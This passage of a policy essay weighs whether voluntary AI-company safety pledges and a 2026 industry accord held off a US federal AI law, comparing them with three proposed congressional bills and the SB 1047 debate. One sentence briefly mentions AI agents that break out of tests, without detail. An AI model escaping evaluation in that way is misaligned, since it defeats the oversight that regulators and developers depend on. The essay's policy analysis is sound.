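The reasons politicians gave are better evidence. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, when asked about the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" those ideas and that consensus was "elusive". Johnson could have given both reasons even if no company had signed the accord.

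Trump came closer to offering voluntary action as a substitute for law. At the signing, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, even though the accord's third layer is an outside examination. Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

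The administration used self-policing to justify having no new rules, but Trump had opposed federal legislation before the accord existed, so the accord more likely provided an argument for this position than changed anyone's mind. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to turn the accord into law. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition, and the report may be based on little more than the accord's own sentence about codifying the steps.

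The model of regulatory threat helps explain why the companies gave up so little. If a federal law would cost a company 100 units but has only a 5% chance of passing while the president opposes it, preventing it is worth at most 5 units to the company, compared with 40 in the earlier example. The companies had other reasons to sign, such as the summer's break-ins and the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, which became public around the time of the signing.

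This differs from the chocolate makers' case, in which supporters of a measure that the House had already passed gave it up in return for a pledge from the companies. The senators who stopped the Warner and Kennedy bills opposed them and did not need a pledge as a reason to object.

Pledges can also divert lawmakers' attention in less obvious ways. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking the White House to speed up defensive AI tools and set strong security standards for autonomous agents. The letter was about protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, and asking the executive branch to act does not prevent anyone from writing a bill, so the letter is weak evidence that the senators were relying on the task force instead of legislating.

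### Proposals for a federal law

There is more evidence that demand for a law is growing than that voluntary pledges are forestalling one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

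| | Who checks the company | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| September accord | An auditor that the company hires | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators embedded in the company, in the September version | Federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator, before release | Federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal regulator |

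The three bills would correct some of the pledges' main weaknesses, since companies would no longer have the final say on their own safety. It is unclear how much companies' record on the pledges influenced the bills, because a sponsor who had never heard of the Seoul deadline could have written the same provisions after reading about the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence of influence is stronger for California's SB 53, whose findings cite companies' uneven reporting as a reason for the law.

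Some companies now want a law too. Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September, when it was a bipartisan proposal to make companies embed outside evaluators in their development work. Amodei has proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access". Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft but no longer runs it, wrote to Congress in December asking for a standalone AI regulator.

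Other industry proposals do not call for a law, or leave its role unclear. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and runs. American law requires most brokerage firms to join that authority, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. An AI standards body that companies could leave at any time would be another voluntary pledge. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release, and Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models.

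### How the debate over SB 1047 compares

In 2024, supporters of California's SB 1047 were already citing the pledges as an argument for a law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said it would require the largest developers to do the safety testing they had repeatedly promised to do. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, Wiener said voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public.

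Wiener spoke months before the Seoul deadline, so his argument did not depend on companies having broken that promise. A pledge can help a bill even while companies are keeping it, because a company that has promised to test its models can't easily call testing unreasonable. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, supported the bill and wrote that they had lost trust in OpenAI to develop its systems safely.

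Some companies that had made the promises still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on the most serious risks should be federal, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom did not justify his veto by claiming that the pledges had made a law unnecessary.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it preferred federal rules, and its support for the FRONTIER Act is consistent with that. The support is also a change from 2025, when OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and the break-in is a more likely reason for that change than anything that happened to the pledges.

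### The case for voluntary measures

Supporters of voluntary measures can argue first that these can start sooner than laws. If the companies meet their December deadline, all six will have an outside auditor about three months after signing. The Illinois audit requirement starts in January 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, and Congress has not voted on it yet. An imperfect audit in 2027 could be more useful than a thorough one in 2029 if the next year is especially dangerous.

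They also have a reasonable argument that a shared standard is more flexible than a law, because companies can revise it at their next meeting, whereas Congress might take years to amend a statute. The House task force published its report in December 2024, and less than two years later the Speaker considered its legislative ideas obsolete. A statute written that winter might have concentrated on chatbots and missed agents that break out of tests.

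The best argument is probably that lawmakers could learn from the first audits before writing rules for auditing. Few people have audited the safety controls of a frontier model, and nobody knows which methods work. A year of trials could show what access an auditor needs, how much an audit costs, and which questions have clear answers. The North Sea countries and the members of the ozone treaties moved from modest commitments to stricter ones as they learned more.

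But this works only if someone outside the companies sees the results. The accord does not require companies to publish their audits or give them to Congress, so legislators could wait a year and know little more than they do now. Publishing a summary of each audit would easily fix this, and a company that objected would weaken its own case for voluntary measures. Speed is also less of an advantage than it seems, because companies can hire auditors while Congress works on a law.

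The record of 2026 leans against the view that pledges prevented a federal law. The president's opposition and the lack of agreement in Congress are enough to explain its absence, and the accord seems to have filled the gap. The record gives somewhat more support to the view that voluntary measures have lost credibility as a substitute for law, since even some signatories are asking for binding rules. But the summer's accidents probably did more to cause this than missed deadlines or rewritten frameworks.

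The accord could still forestall a law in 2027. Democrats will lead the new Congress that meets in January, between the accord's two deadlines, so a bill is more likely to reach the president than it was in September. The president would probably still veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. If members who might vote for an override instead ask to wait for the auditors' first reports, which have no due date, the accord will have begun to delay a law.
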